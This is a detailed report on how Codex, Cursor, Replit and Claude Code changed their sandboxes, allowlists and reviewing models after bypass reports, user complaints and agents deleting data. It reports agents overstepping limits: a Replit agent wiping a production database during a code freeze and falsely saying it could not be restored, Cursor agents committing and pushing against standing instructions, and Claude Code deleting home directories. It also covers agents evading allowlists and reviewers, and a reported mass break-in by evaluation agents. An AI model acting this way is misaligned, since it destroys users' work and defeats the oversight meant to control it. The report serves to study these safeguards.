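According to documentation from June 2026, OpenAI recommends the first combination for folders under version control and `read-only` with `on-request` for others. Codex can search the web even when commands have no network access. By default it uses an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages, which gives an attacker fewer chances to get new instructions to the model.

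### From Landlock to Bubblewrap on Linux

OpenAI built the first proper Linux sandbox for Codex with help from its own security team. The sandbox combined two features of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Landlock lets a program give up access to parts of the file system before it starts another program. Seccomp filters the requests a program can make to the kernel, including those that open network connections. From May 2025, Codex started a small helper program that applied both sets of restrictions to itself and then replaced itself with the command the model had proposed, so the command was restricted from the start.

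If a command could write to the project folder, Landlock couldn't stop it from writing to folders inside that one. This mattered for Codex because OpenAI wanted to protect `.git`, the folder where Git stores a project's history and settings. Git can also run scripts from `.git`, so a sandboxed command could change a script that would later run outside the sandbox when the developer used Git. OpenAI made `.git` read-only on Macs in August 2025, with the stated aim of making Full Auto safer, but Landlock's limitation made this harder on Linux.

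On 14 January 2026 OpenAI tried to fix this by adding read-only mounts, which let a command read a folder but not change it, on top of Landlock. The sandbox failed to start on machines that don't let ordinary programs create the private view of the system that these mounts require. By that evening OpenAI had made Codex fall back to Landlock alone on those machines. The next morning, about 25 hours after adding the mounts, OpenAI removed them.

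Three weeks later, OpenAI tried Bubblewrap, which Claude Code also uses on Linux. Bubblewrap can make a project writable while keeping its `.git` read-only. OpenAI gave this as a main reason for the move, along with finer control over network access. It copied Bubblewrap's source code into Codex on 2 February and added the new sandbox as an optional setting two days later. On 11 March, OpenAI (2026) made Bubblewrap the default while keeping seccomp, and the change reached users in version 0.115.0.

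Besides causing the failures on Ubuntu, the move ended Codex's support for the first version of Microsoft's system for running Linux programs on Windows. Native Windows has its own sandbox, which many users had asked for.

OpenAI has both tightened and loosened the sandbox in response to user reports. It loosened some restrictions because ordinary tools had stopped working. In August 2025, a contributor who couldn't run a common Rust code checker in the sandbox got OpenAI to permit more kinds of communication between programs on the same machine. In February 2026, Codex gave commands access to the system's source of random numbers, which Git and encryption software sometimes need. OpenAI also concluded that one restriction, which it believed it had imposed "out of an abundance of caution", added no protection, and relaxed it.

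A security advisory from September 2025, CVE-2025-59532, described a case where the sandbox was too loose. Codex could treat a folder chosen by the model as the project folder, which let commands change files outside the real project, though the network block still held. OpenAI rated the flaw as high severity and, in version 0.39.0, tied the boundary to the folder where the user had started the session. The advisory is good evidence of where that fix came from. OpenAI planned the original sandbox itself, but people who found its limits too loose or too tight have since done much to shape them.

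### Rules for individual commands

OpenAI planned exceptions to the sandbox from the start. In April 2025 it told users they would soon be able to let chosen commands run automatically with network access, once it was confident in "additional safeguards".

Command rules now do something close to this. A rule matches the beginning of a command and tells Codex to allow it outside the sandbox, ask the user, or forbid it. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) gives the example of a rule allowing two commands for viewing proposed code changes on GitHub, which need the network but change nothing. OpenAI says it uses rules to avoid treating every shell command as equally safe, so that routine work can proceed while riskier commands wait for a person's approval or don't run at all.

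Codex CLI had rules by January 2026, when version 0.78.0 let people attach a written justification to them. This helps a colleague who finds an odd exception a year later decide whether it is safe to delete.

As with Claude Code, some users write rules that are far too broad. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allowed every command beginning with `python`. Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the sandbox's protection. OpenAI also found one configuration file that always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no sandbox and no prompts.

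### A reviewing model at the sandbox's edge

Those broad rules were among OpenAI's stated reasons for adding automatic review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) also reported that frustrated users switched to full access, and that others approved commands they didn't understand. Productivity was another reason, because long tasks stalled whenever Codex needed network access and nobody was there to approve it.

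According to *Codex CLI Approval Framework* (Vaughan, 2026), an independent blog post, version 0.115.0, which also moved Linux to Bubblewrap, introduced the reviewing model as the "guardian" in a feature named Smart Approvals. OpenAI released it as Auto-review in the second half of April 2026, about a month after Anthropic's auto mode. Files in the source code still use the name Guardian.

Codex's reviewer has a narrower job than Claude Code's. Anthropic's model examines most shell commands, whereas OpenAI's sees only requests that already need approval, most of them to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrated the difference with 10,000 actions from the company's internal use:

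- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720.
- It refused 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of these and stopped to ask the user after the other 3.

With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI put the overall reduction at roughly 200-fold. In this example, the sandbox handles about 93% of actions without a second model having to judge them. However, the second model doesn't review commands that stay within the sandbox's limits, and these can still do harm, such as wrecking unsaved work in the project folder.

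For each request, the reviewer considers what the user asked for, the environment, the security policy and the likely consequences. It can approve a somewhat risky action if the user plainly requested it. OpenAI used a separate model call because it trains the main agent to finish tasks, which pushes it toward looking for ways around a refusal. If the review breaks down or takes too long, the action doesn't run. Repeated refusals stop the agent altogether, partly to discourage it from trying to game the reviewer.

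In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. It also caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run hostile code, expose secrets or upload data. When the test included other attacks, such as destructive deletion, it caught 90.2%, though Trębacz and colleagues considered most of the extra misses too minor to block. Anthropic's reviewer missed 17% of overstepping cases, but Anthropic tested it on real incidents, so these results don't show that OpenAI's reviewer is better.

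OpenAI didn't present the reviewer as a replacement for the sandbox. Its testers had found ways to mislead the reviewer, and Trębacz and colleagues warned that a model hiding its aims could make a request look harmless. Matin had said in June 2025 that he thought monitors based on language models couldn't yet match the certainty of a fixed limit. OpenAI still shipped one ten months later, largely because users were already bypassing the fixed limits. As of June 2026, the reviewer was still optional.

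### What OpenAI tightened in 2026

Codex by now had several overlapping ways to set permissions, and OpenAI began removing some. One was `--full-auto`, a command-line shortcut descended from the original Full Auto mode. OpenAI deprecated it, marking it for later removal, in version 0.128.0 and said it was steering users toward explicit permission profiles. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes three built-in profiles, which correspond to the three sandbox modes. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* reports that an early build of version 0.152.0 removed the shortcut completely.

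The Full Auto shortcut had become confusing. At launch, it ran commands in the sandbox without prompts. By June 2026, OpenAI described it as `workspace-write` with the `on-request` policy, which most users already had by default. Vaughan later still described it as running without prompts, and wrongly thought OpenAI had never documented it. He writes guides to Codex, so ordinary users probably misread the setting too. Removing the shortcut cleared up that confusion but didn't make the sandbox stronger.

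OpenAI also retired `untrusted`, an approval policy under which Codex ran only known safe, read-only commands without asking. The policy got that name in June 2025, when an OpenAI engineer decided that "trusted" described a command more accurately than "safe" (OpenAI, *codex-rs*, 2025). Version 0.149.0 removed it on 20 August 2026. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) reports that Codex now stops with an error if a user's settings still include it.

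Vaughan counts this as hardening, which is only partly right. Stopping with an error is safer than quietly substituting another policy. But `untrusted` asked for approval of many commands that `on-request` runs inside the sandbox without asking, so people who relied on `untrusted` now see fewer prompts unless they write rules to restore them. OpenAI was relying more on the sandbox and less on human review.

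A code change from February 2026 suggests why OpenAI removed `untrusted` in August. The change is preserved in *Agent IDE* (2026), a project built on a copy of the Codex code. OpenAI was deprecating an approval policy because it performed worse than `on-request` and the company wanted fewer configurations that worked much better. That policy was apparently not `untrusted`, which OpenAI's documentation still listed as a normal choice in June. The same reasoning would apply to `untrusted`, but its role in the August removal is an inference.

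The third change made Codex refuse to run a command when it can't enforce a limit on it. In February 2026 OpenAI added settings to restrict which files a command could read, but at first only the Mac sandbox could apply them. On Linux and Windows, Codex refused to run commands under such a restriction. OpenAI explained that the alternative was "silently granting broader access than intended". Engineers call this kind of refusal failing closed, and it is the opposite of the April 2025 fix for Windows.

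Vaughan reports that version 0.150.0 extended the principle by blocking files on Linux and Windows whose permissions Codex couldn't determine. Tech Dev Notes' *Codex CLI 0.150.0* (2026) dates that release to 26 August. Vaughan's details need some caution, because he describes the Linux sandbox as still based on Landlock months after OpenAI made Bubblewrap the default. The February change is better evidence of OpenAI's intent, because its engineers wrote down the reason.

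### Whether the July break-in was a cause

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by the independent evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Codex's permissions changed several times in the following weeks, which may or may not have been a response to the attack.

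| Change | When OpenAI made it | Evidence of a link to July |
|---|---|---|
| Deprecation of `--full-auto` | By June 2026 | None, because it came first |
| First sandbox to fail closed on read limits | February 2026 | None, because it came first |
| Safer defaults for automatic review | 5 August 2026 | Timing only |
| Removal of `untrusted` | 20 August 2026 | Timing only |
| Wider blocking on Linux and Windows | 26 August 2026 | Timing only |

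The 5 August change is the closest in subject. OpenAI's summary of version 0.146.1 mentions safer defaults for "cyber-capable" models, those with strong hacking skills, but no specific incident. Such models had just demonstrated those skills. In *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime*, Vaughan (2026) attributes the release to several pressures that month, starting with research by the security company Wiz into ways of escaping a sandbox. OpenAI hasn't confirmed his interpretation.

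The other August changes continued work that OpenAI had started by February. They also affect how Codex runs on a developer's machine, whereas the July agents escaped from a test environment that OpenAI had set up. It isn't clear that retiring an approval policy would have stopped those agents. The break-in may have made OpenAI move faster, but nothing published so far shows that it did.

Later code changes seem to have had more ordinary causes. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), a profile of an OpenAI engineer who did much of the work on the Linux sandbox, describes ten substantial changes to Codex between September and November. Six include a reason, and none of the ten mentions the break-in. One fixed a fault that could give a read-only session permission to change files when the user resumed it. Another stopped a sandboxed command from redirecting where Codex saved its final answer. According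 to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), version 0.170.0 fixed a similar problem on 18 November, in which a conversation started by another could lose the first one's sandbox restrictions.

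## How user complaints and vulnerability reports changed command approval in Cursor

Cursor developed in nearly the opposite order to Codex. The code editor let its agent run commands without asking from December 2024, but its maker, usually also called Cursor, didn't add a sandbox until autumn 2025. In between, users and outside researchers kept finding ways around the lists of commands meant to restrict the agent. The sandbox addressed the researchers' concerns fairly well, but many users wanted their lists back. Cursor had become Grok Build by December 2026, but all these changes happened under the old name.

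### The end of the denylist

Cursor (2024) introduced Yolo Mode on 17 December 2024, in a release note with one line about letting the agent "auto-run terminal commands". By mid-2025 users could restrict the mode with an allowlist and a denylist, which names the commands that need approval and lets all others run. The allowlist could confuse people. In *Auto-Run in Agent Mode*, a user of version 0.49.5 complained that Cursor still asked about commands when the allowlist was empty, although that is how an empty allowlist should work.

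The denylist suited users who wanted to block a few commands. In June 2025, jger's *Cursor execute git alone and commit his changes* reported that the agent had made a Git commit, which records changes in a project's history, before jger could check the work. Jger put `git` on the denylist. The next month, tumeden's *Agent Bypasses Denylist* described an agent that had started a program on the denylist because it wrote the command in a form the list didn't match. The agent seems to have been simply carrying out its task, and no attacker was involved.

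Researchers at Backslash Security, which sells protection for AI coding tools, found that the weakness in Cursor's denylist was general. Information Security Buzz reported on 21 July 2025 that they had bypassed it in four ways, and that Cursor had acknowledged the problem and would deprecate the feature in version 1.3. Cursor released that version within days and listed the removal of the denylist "in favor of allowlists" as a security improvement in the changelog.

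There is good evidence that Backslash's research caused the removal. Cursor gave security as its reason and confirmed the removal when it acknowledged Backslash's findings. Backslash Security's *Cursor IDE Security Best Practices & Tips* (2025) also attributes the removal to those findings. However, Backslash has a commercial interest in that account, and Cursor's release note doesn't name Backslash, so the evidence is slightly weaker than a record that directly links the two. Tumeden's report exposed the same weakness in the same month, but only the timing connects it to the removal.

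The denylist gave users false assurance, but it was also the simplest way to have Cursor ask about a few commands and run the rest. After Cursor removed it, users went looking for it. In *Is Cursor Agent denylist not on settings UI now?*, one user wanted Cursor to ask every time before running high-risk commands such as `rm`, which deletes files, and to run harmless ones without asking.

In *Executes commands without permission*, positron described a separate problem with the same release, version 1.3.0, which had apparently turned on auto-run without being asked. Cursor's staff apologised and promised a fix.

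### The allowlist had holes too

An allowlist is safer than a denylist because Cursor asks for approval before running any command the user didn't think to list. But an allowlist still works by matching text, and researchers found several cases where Cursor misidentified the programs a command would run.

Version 1.3, the release that steered users toward allowlists, also fixed a flaw that let commands outside the list run without approval. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, published an entry on the flaw on 1 August, *CVE-2025-54131* (2025), which gives it a medium severity score of 6.4 out of 10. The security company HiddenLayer reported another such flaw on 26 November. HiddenLayer's *Allowlist Bypass in Run Terminal Tool Allows Arbitrary Code Execution* (2025) scores it 9.8 and lists version 2.0 as the first version without it. Both advisories link the flaw to the version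 that fixed it.

A third report suggests that Cursor had begun to doubt the whole approach. In *The Agent Security Paradox When Trusted Commands In Cursor Become Attack Vectors*, the researcher danusminimus describes telling Cursor about a flaw on 11 August 2025. By that account, Cursor called it a "systemic issue" in September, said it had two major initiatives under way, and released a fix in January 2026. Cursor was testing its sandbox with users by mid-October, so the sandbox may have been one of those initiatives. But danusminimus doesn't name them, so only the timing connects the researchers' reports to the decision to build a sandbox.

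### What the 2.0 sandbox allowed

Cursor first offered the sandbox as a beta in version 1.7. At the end of October 2025, it made the sandbox the default on Macs in version 2.0, at first only for people on individual paid plans.

*Agent Sandboxing*, Cursor's forum announcement, says the company introduced sandboxing because of how people used allowlists. Users had allowed whole shells, which can run other commands, and apparently harmless tools such as `find`, which can do much more than find files. Instead of building a far more detailed allowlist, Cursor chose to let the operating system limit what any command could do. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, a later article by Cursor engineers Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, gives approval fatigue as the main reason and says it gets worse when people run several agents at once. Neither stated reason involves a vulnerability report.

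Inside the sandbox, a command could read most files on the computer but change only those in the open project and the temporary folder. It couldn't use the network or open files that the user had hidden from Cursor. The agent had to ask for any further access. Users could loosen the limits with two settings, one for network access and another to "allow git writes without approval".

On a Mac, Cursor used Seatbelt, as Claude Code and Codex do. Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines because they start too slowly and use too much memory, and containers because they can run only Linux programs. On Linux, Cursor combined Landlock and seccomp, the two kernel features in Codex's first Linux sandbox. If a Linux machine can't support the sandbox, Cursor asks for approval before running commands, whereas Claude Code by default runs them without a sandbox.

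According to Betts and colleagues, sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. They don't give a sample size or explain how they chose the groups, so the figure is only a rough guide. When they wrote, about a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox.

The sandbox also changed what the allowlist did. Cursor had previously asked before running any command that wasn't on the list, so an empty list made it ask about every command. Cursor's *2.0 · Changelog* explains that unlisted commands would now run automatically in the sandbox. In February 2026 a user tested this with an empty allowlist and reported in *Command Allowlist is silently ignored when "Auto-Run in Sandbox" is enabled* that the agent ran a command immediately. An empty list no longer made Cursor ask about commands that could run in the sandbox.

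Cursor had announced that the change "maintains the existing level of security". That was a fair claim about outside attacks, because the sandbox would stop a tricked agent from sending a stolen file over the network, even if a researcher had just found a new way around the allowlist. But a user who had left `git reset` off the allowlist because it can discard a day's work lost that protection, since the sandbox let commands change the project.

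### "Obey allow-list!"

In mid-October 2025, before version 2.0 was out, a user on version 1.7.46 reported in *Dangerous change in last update!* that the agent had run `git commit` although the command wasn't on the allowlist. Under "expected behavior" the user wrote "Obey allow-list!"

Cursor's first reply described the sandbox as safer because it "doesn't affect your real file system". But the sandbox gave commands access to the real project, and the commit had gone into the project's real history. The user tried several combinations of settings, but with each one Cursor either asked about every command or ran commands that weren't on the list.

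This user acknowledged that a commit doesn't usually destroy anything, but worried that it could slip unreviewed code into a shared project under the developer's own name, and that colleagues would have to untangle it.

Other reports soon followed. In *Agents git committing when they shouldn't*, a user had allowed `git diff` and `git add` but not `git commit`, so that they could review each commit first, but the agent committed anyway. Cursor's staff called the bypass a "known issue" with the new sandbox, and gave the same answer in November in *Cursor Able to git commit with out user permission in sandbox mode* (2025). The same month, the user who started *2.0.73*, a thread named after a version of Cursor, lost earlier edits when the agent ran `git checkout` to undo a single change. Staff replied that this "confirms the bug".

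Each time, staff suggested a setting called Legacy Terminal Tool, which brought back Cursor's older way of running commands, removed the sandbox options and made the allowlist work again. Users welcomed it but doubted it would last, because companies usually call a feature "legacy" before they remove it. Alex Campbell, who had threatened in *Tool/command allow-list gone in 2.0?* to cancel a subscription over the missing allowlist, switched to the legacy tool and called the decision "a very strange product choice". Staff said many users had asked for an allowlist in the new terminal, but there was no timeline for one.

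In February 2026 Cursor staff still called the behaviour a known issue, but now said that the sandbox was "meant to replace the allowlist". They conceded only that the settings page was confusing, because it still displayed the allowlist as if it were active. The 2.0 release note supports this explanation. Cursor had intended unlisted commands to run in the sandbox from the start, and the staff who called the behaviour a bug in November either didn't know this or expected the design to change.

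The complaints continued. In March 2026, a user asked the agent to investigate an error and propose a fix, but it also committed code, according to *Cursor Agent suddenly committing things to Git on its own*. Staff again recommended the legacy setting.

Codex would probably have handled these commits differently, because its Mac sandbox already kept the whole `.git` folder read-only, and Git has to write there to record a commit. By June 2026 Cursor protected only the parts of that folder that an attacker could use to escape the sandbox, including Git's settings and the scripts that Git runs automatically. An unwanted commit doesn't help an attacker escape, so Cursor's engineers weren't guarding against it.

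### When the sandbox broke the build

Some developers found the sandbox too strict. In *Limit auto-sandbox commands*, one reported that `dotnet` commands, which build and test programs for Microsoft's .NET platform, timed out in the sandbox. This developer had written an instruction to run them outside the sandbox, but the agent ignored it about 80% of the time. Another .NET developer kept getting permission errors and had to choose between allowing everything and approving commands one by one. A third user, whose project used the package manager `pnpm`, blamed the sandbox for a memory leak that had twice forced a shutdown of the computer.

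Cursor's staff suggested replacing the allowlist with hooks. A hook could let the `dotnet` commands through, and the agent could help write it. This would have restored a fixed rule, but the user would have had to maintain a script to do what one allowlist entry had done before.

Betts and colleagues had seen a related failure in their own tests, where the agent often retried a command the sandbox had blocked without requesting wider access. When they began telling the agent which limit had caused the failure, it recovered much better. Yet a user of a version from late January 2026 still saw agents fail in the sandbox, become "bewildered" and then ask for permission.

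Failures of this kind can also lose users' work. In *Allow list disappears unless you choose sandbox* (April 2026), JenC described losing an untracked file, one that Git had no copy of, after hours of work on it. According to the agent's post-mortem, the sandbox caused a command for setting changes aside to fail halfway, and the agent then deleted the only remaining copy while cleaning up. JenC recovered the file from the chat transcript. An agent's explanation of its own mistake isn't strong evidence, but this one is plausible.

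### Users wanted rules they could predict

In these threads, the same user was often both impatient with approval prompts and cautious about risky commands. In *No allow list for commands in plan mode?*, jrista wanted harmless commands to run without interruption and said that approving each one by hand "decimated my velocity". But jrista never wanted the agent to run `rm`, `git reset` or `ssh`, which connects to other computers, without express permission, with or without a sandbox. After the update removed the allowlist, jrista went back through older versions of Cursor until one restored it.

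Jrista used prompts not only for safety but also to stop the agent at chosen points and decide whether it was going in the right direction. Even a secure sandbox can't provide those stops, because its purpose is to let work continue.

Campbell wanted `pytest`, a program that runs tests, to start without a prompt, but did not want the agent to be able to run any command that way. The user who opened *No option to use allowlist without sandbox* in early 2026 argued more generally that lists and sandboxes "solve different problems in different ways" and should have separate settings.

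This seems right. A developer can read an allowlist and know in advance when Cursor will ask, but may not know when it will ask with a sandbox, because that depends on which files and addresses the command turns out to need. The bypasses show that the allowlist was less dependable than it looked, but most of them worked only if someone was trying to trick the agent. A list that works nearly all the time is still very useful for the everyday problem of an agent that commits too readily.

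Cursor's staff also had a reasonable case for the sandbox. One told jrista that some users had trouble with the allowlist and that the sandbox was "the safe approach". In *Cursor default "Auto-Run Mode" "Command Allowlist" is recklessly dangerous*, from spring 2026, a user had opened the entire disk as the project and found that the agent could change anything on it. A staff member replied that the project folder is the sandbox's boundary, so opening the whole disk defeats it. The user asked whether that reasoning would satisfy a company that keeps all its code in one enormous project. The staff member was right about how the sandbox works, but the user's objection holds because the sandbox doesn't protect files inside the project.

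The forum also gave users inconsistent accounts of the rules. One reply in *Where is the terminal command allowlist?* said that Cursor had removed the allowlist page and now handled permissions "dynamically", but did not mention the legacy setting.

The complaints don't show how many users were unhappy. The related threads listed in *Running in Sandbox vs Allowlist* (2025) include Campbell's complaint, with 767 views, and a question about turning the sandbox off, with 1,038. Those are small numbers for a product that Backslash said had about a million users, and people who liked the sandbox had little reason to post. The threads are better evidence of what the unhappy users wanted, because people on different systems and versions kept describing the same thing.

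### Auto-review and a separate Allowlist mode

Cursor released Auto-review in version 3.6 on 29 May 2026, according to VibecodedThis's *Cursor 3.6 Adds Auto-review*. It combines the earlier controls in a fixed order. Commands on the allowlist run immediately, and other commands run in the sandbox if they can. Anything else goes to a classifier, a second model that can allow the action, make the agent look for another approach, or prompt the user. Web requests and calls to external tools can't use the sandbox, so they go to the classifier unless a list allows them. Cursor added the mode to its command-line tool on 22 June, according to its *CLI Changelog* (2026).

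Approval fatigue is again the stated reason. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak also mention corporate customers who had seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, which must have made the tool tiresome to use. They don't cite the forum complaints or the Cursor agent's deletion of a production database in 2026.

Cursor's classifier can open files before deciding whether to approve a command, so it can check the contents of a script and not just its name. Anthropic's reviewing model never receives tool results. Cursor's classifier has more information than Anthropic's about what a command will do, but it may also read a file that someone has written to mislead it.

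Gomes and McPeak tested the classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of internal work and on artificial cases, such as agents reading secrets or changing production data. They ran cases repeatedly because a classifier that allows the same action six times and blocks it four times probably has unclear instructions. In real use, it blocked about 4% of the actions it reviewed, and about 7% of chats had at least one interruption. These figures measure convenience, but Gomes and McPeak give no rate for dangerous actions that the classifier allowed, so its protection can't be compared with Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

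Cursor also accommodated users who wanted fixed rules. In April, JenC could see an allowlist only after choosing the sandbox. By June, Allowlist was a separate mode with an optional sandbox for shell commands, and Cursor recommended it to people who want "deterministic behavior". Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), which tracks changes to the documentation, recorded on 23 June that Cursor had removed its references to a deprecated mode called "Allowlist (with Sandbox)".

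The difference is easiest to see with one command that is on the list and one that isn't:

| Mode | `git status`, on the list | `git commit`, not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Allowlist before the sandbox | Runs | Cursor asks |
| Auto-Run in Sandbox, from version 2.0 | Runs | Runs in the sandbox |
| Auto-review, from version 3.6 | Runs | Runs in the sandbox if it can, otherwise goes to the classifier |
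| Allowlist in June 2026, sandbox off | Runs | Cursor asks |

The change in the last row gives users almost exactly what they had been asking for since October, though only the timing suggests that their requests caused it. Cursor's announcement doesn't credit any users or link to any threads. The timing is stronger evidence than usual because staff had acknowledged this specific request and said the team knew about it. But Cursor also needed a strict alternative to offer beside a classifier that makes mistakes, and it might have separated the modes for that reason alone.

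The best-documented response to a user request was much smaller. After Cursor let users and administrators choose which internet addresses sandboxed commands could reach, in February 2026, two people on the forum asked what the built-in list contained. Cursor added the list to its documentation and told them.

### Best-effort protection

Cursor also became more careful about what it promised. Its forum announcement, *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls the new mode a "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary" and advises people who need strict control to use Allowlist. The June documentation describes allowlists as best-effort too. The two statements are compatible if "strict" means predictable, since an allowlist gives users a firm rule for ordinary work, though a determined attacker may still get past it.

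The researchers probably influenced this wording, which followed a year of reported bypasses. Danusminimus quotes similar guidance from Cursor alongside the account of the flaw. But Cursor hasn't tied the wording to any report, so the only evidence for this link, too, is timing. The wording also helps Cursor, which can more easily treat the next bypass as a known limitation.

Cursor has had to repair its sandbox. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-50548* describes a flaw that let an agent write files outside the project until Cursor fixed it in version 3.0. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-73217* describes another that let commands run outside the sandbox on Macs until version 3.1.2.

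Auto-review doesn't fully solve the commit problem. Users can write instructions in plain English, such as requiring approval for every command that changes a cloud service, but the classifier checks only commands that the allowlist and sandbox haven't already handled. A commit can usually run in the sandbox, so an instruction about commits may never be applied. *Committing and pushing when asked not to* describes a user who had a standing rule against both. In August 2026 the user told the agent "Do it and let me review", and it committed the work and pushed it to the shared server.

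In the thread *Bug* (2026), another user that month tried to combine exact rules with the classifier. A settings file can allow `git status` without allowing `git push`, but adding such a list to the file switched Auto-review off. Staff suggested using the list in Cursor's settings window, which works with Auto-review, but the user pointed out that it could only allow or refuse `git` as a whole. In October 2025 users had described lists that allowed `git diff` but not `git commit`, so that window had apparently become less precise. Staff accepted the objection and called the combination "missing functionality", but gave no date for adding it.

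## What vendors changed after agents deleted users' data

When an agent destroys someone's data and the owner reports it publicly, the vendor usually has to respond within days. The reason for a new safeguard should therefore be clearer after an accident than it was in the long argument over Cursor's allowlist. But the evidence can still be misleading, because vendors had sometimes started work on a safeguard before the accident that seems to have prompted it.

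### The deletion at Replit

Replit is a website where people build apps by describing what they want to an agent, often without knowing how to program. This is known as vibe coding. Unlike Claude Code or Codex CLI, Replit also hosts the finished apps and their databases.

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent deleted the production database of an app that Jason Lemkin had been building for nine days. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. The database held the app's live data on 1,206 executives and about 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should stop making changes, and according to SaaStr he gave it eleven warnings in capital letters, but it kept changing code.

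The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he later recovered it manually (Fortune, 2025). According to TechTarget, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the agent hadn't had access to the right internal documentation. That lack of information explains the false claim at least as well as SaaStr's description of the agent as panicking and lying.

Replit had backups, but only Lemkin's instruction protected the live data from the agent. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* explains that Replit used the same database for preview, testing and production. Lemkin hadn't realised this. Whenever the agent tested something in his app, it was working on the live data.

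Masad responded publicly on 20 July, calling the deletion "unacceptable" and saying it "should never be possible". He promised separate databases for development and production, better ways to restore a project, and a planning-only mode in which the agent couldn't change the code. He also pointed out, in a statement quoted by The Stack, that Replit could already restore a whole project with one click.

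### What Replit had already planned

Four relevant changes followed by early September:

| Change | First public sign | When it shipped | Evidence that the accident caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | 15 May 2025 | Beta on 21 July | Stated reason, but Replit had planned it earlier |
| Easier restoring | May 2025 | Additions by 8 August | Stated reason, but the main tools already existed |
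| Agent access to Replit's documentation | 20 July 2025 | 1 August | Stated reason |
| Plan mode | 20 July 2025 | 5 September | Stated reason, but a rival already had one |

The separate databases matter most, because they would have prevented the deletion. Replit launched them in beta for new apps on 21 July and planned to move existing apps over automatically, according to Plushcap's *July 2025 Summaries* (2025), a digest of Replit's blog. The launch came one day after Masad's statement, which is too little time to design and test such a change.

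Replit had announced the separation two months before the accident, in a post titled "Replit: The Safest Place for Vibe Coding", which Plushcap dates to 15 May. According to Plushcap's summary, Replit also said it was putting its agent in a sandbox so that it couldn't accidentally erase important files. Replit's engineers had evidently foreseen this risk. Some users had been asking how to keep test data and live data apart since at least January.

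On 29 July Replit published another post, presenting the separate databases and the other changes as ways to prevent accidents like Lemkin's. The post doesn't show that the accident led Replit to separate the databases, though anyone who read only that post would conclude that it did. A vendor can honestly say that a feature will prevent a recent accident even if it started building the feature for other reasons. The accident may well have sped up the release, and SaaStr thinks it did, but only the timing supports that.

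Restore features have a similar history. In mid-May Replit (2025) released previews of an app's earlier versions and a "time travel" tool for moving through a project's history. Its release notes for 8 August list "rollback suggestions". That addition fits the accident, where Lemkin's problem was that the agent had told him restoring wouldn't work.

Masad identified the missing documentation as a fault on 20 July, and on 1 August Replit announced that the agent could read all of the company's public documentation. This small change had the clearest link to the accident. The same release made it easier to tell databases apart.

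Replit released plan mode on 5 September, describing it as a way to ask questions, brainstorm and draw up a list of tasks before switching to build mode (Replit, 2025). Masad had connected the idea to complaints about code freezes, which he said Replit had heard "loud and clear", and had said that work on plan mode was already under way. Anthropic had given Claude Code a plan mode in June, as Sawers (2025) points out in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode*, so Replit may have copied an idea that the accident made more urgent. Replit's users had also been improvising, and one had found that an agent told to write its plan in a text file almost always did only that.

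SaaStr doubted that a planning mode would enforce a code freeze. The mode stops the agent from changing code, which Lemkin's instructions in capital letters failed to do. But the user has to choose it, and one click on "Start Building" ends the freeze.

Replit's current rule for databases is stricter. According to its documentation, the agent can't modify the production database and reads a copy of it instead. Publishing a new version of the app still carries some risk, because Replit then updates the production database with any structural changes the agent made to the development database. For example, if the agent renamed a column, the user has to confirm the rename or lose the column's data. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy and asks for approval before applying them. Users probably read that approval prompt more carefully than most, since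 they publish much less often than an agent runs commands.

The separation also took a long time to reach every app. Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so both apps could use the same data. Replit didn't shut down those shared databases until 8 June 2026.

### Claude Code and the one-day test

Claude Code runs on the developer's own machine, so every file the developer keeps there is at risk. On 21 October 2025, Mike Wolak reported in the tool's public issue tracker that Claude Code had run a delete command. The command wiped his home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files and settings. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, says the machine was running Ubuntu inside Windows.

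Anthropic also released Claude Code's sandbox in October 2025. By default the sandbox stops commands from changing files outside the project, so it would probably have prevented this deletion if Wolak had been using it. Someone who knew only the month could easily conclude that Anthropic had built it in response.

gentic.news' *Claude Code's File-Deletion Track Record Spurs Community Safety Guide* dates the sandbox's release to 20 October and the deletion to 21 October, so the deletion can't have prompted the release. The site publishes AI-generated articles.

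Docker gives 21 October as the day Wolak filed the report, so the deletion may have happened earlier. But even if it happened a few days earlier, Anthropic couldn't have built a sandbox for two operating systems between the deletion and the release. An accident can explain a feature only if it happened before the work on that feature, which for a large feature means weeks or months before the release. Replit's database beta doesn't meet this condition either.

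Dates are thus much better at ruling out a cause than at establishing one.

More deletions followed, including one in December 2025 in which Claude Code deleted most of the files on a user's Mac. Willison (2025) quoted Claude's explanation, based on the log, that a command for cleaning up three project folders also listed the home directory. This is better evidence than most explanations from a model because the command itself is visible. Docker reports that the user lost years of project files and family photos and couldn't recover any of them because the drive had already cleared the space. The deletion also removed saved logins, so Claude Code could no longer connect to Anthropic.

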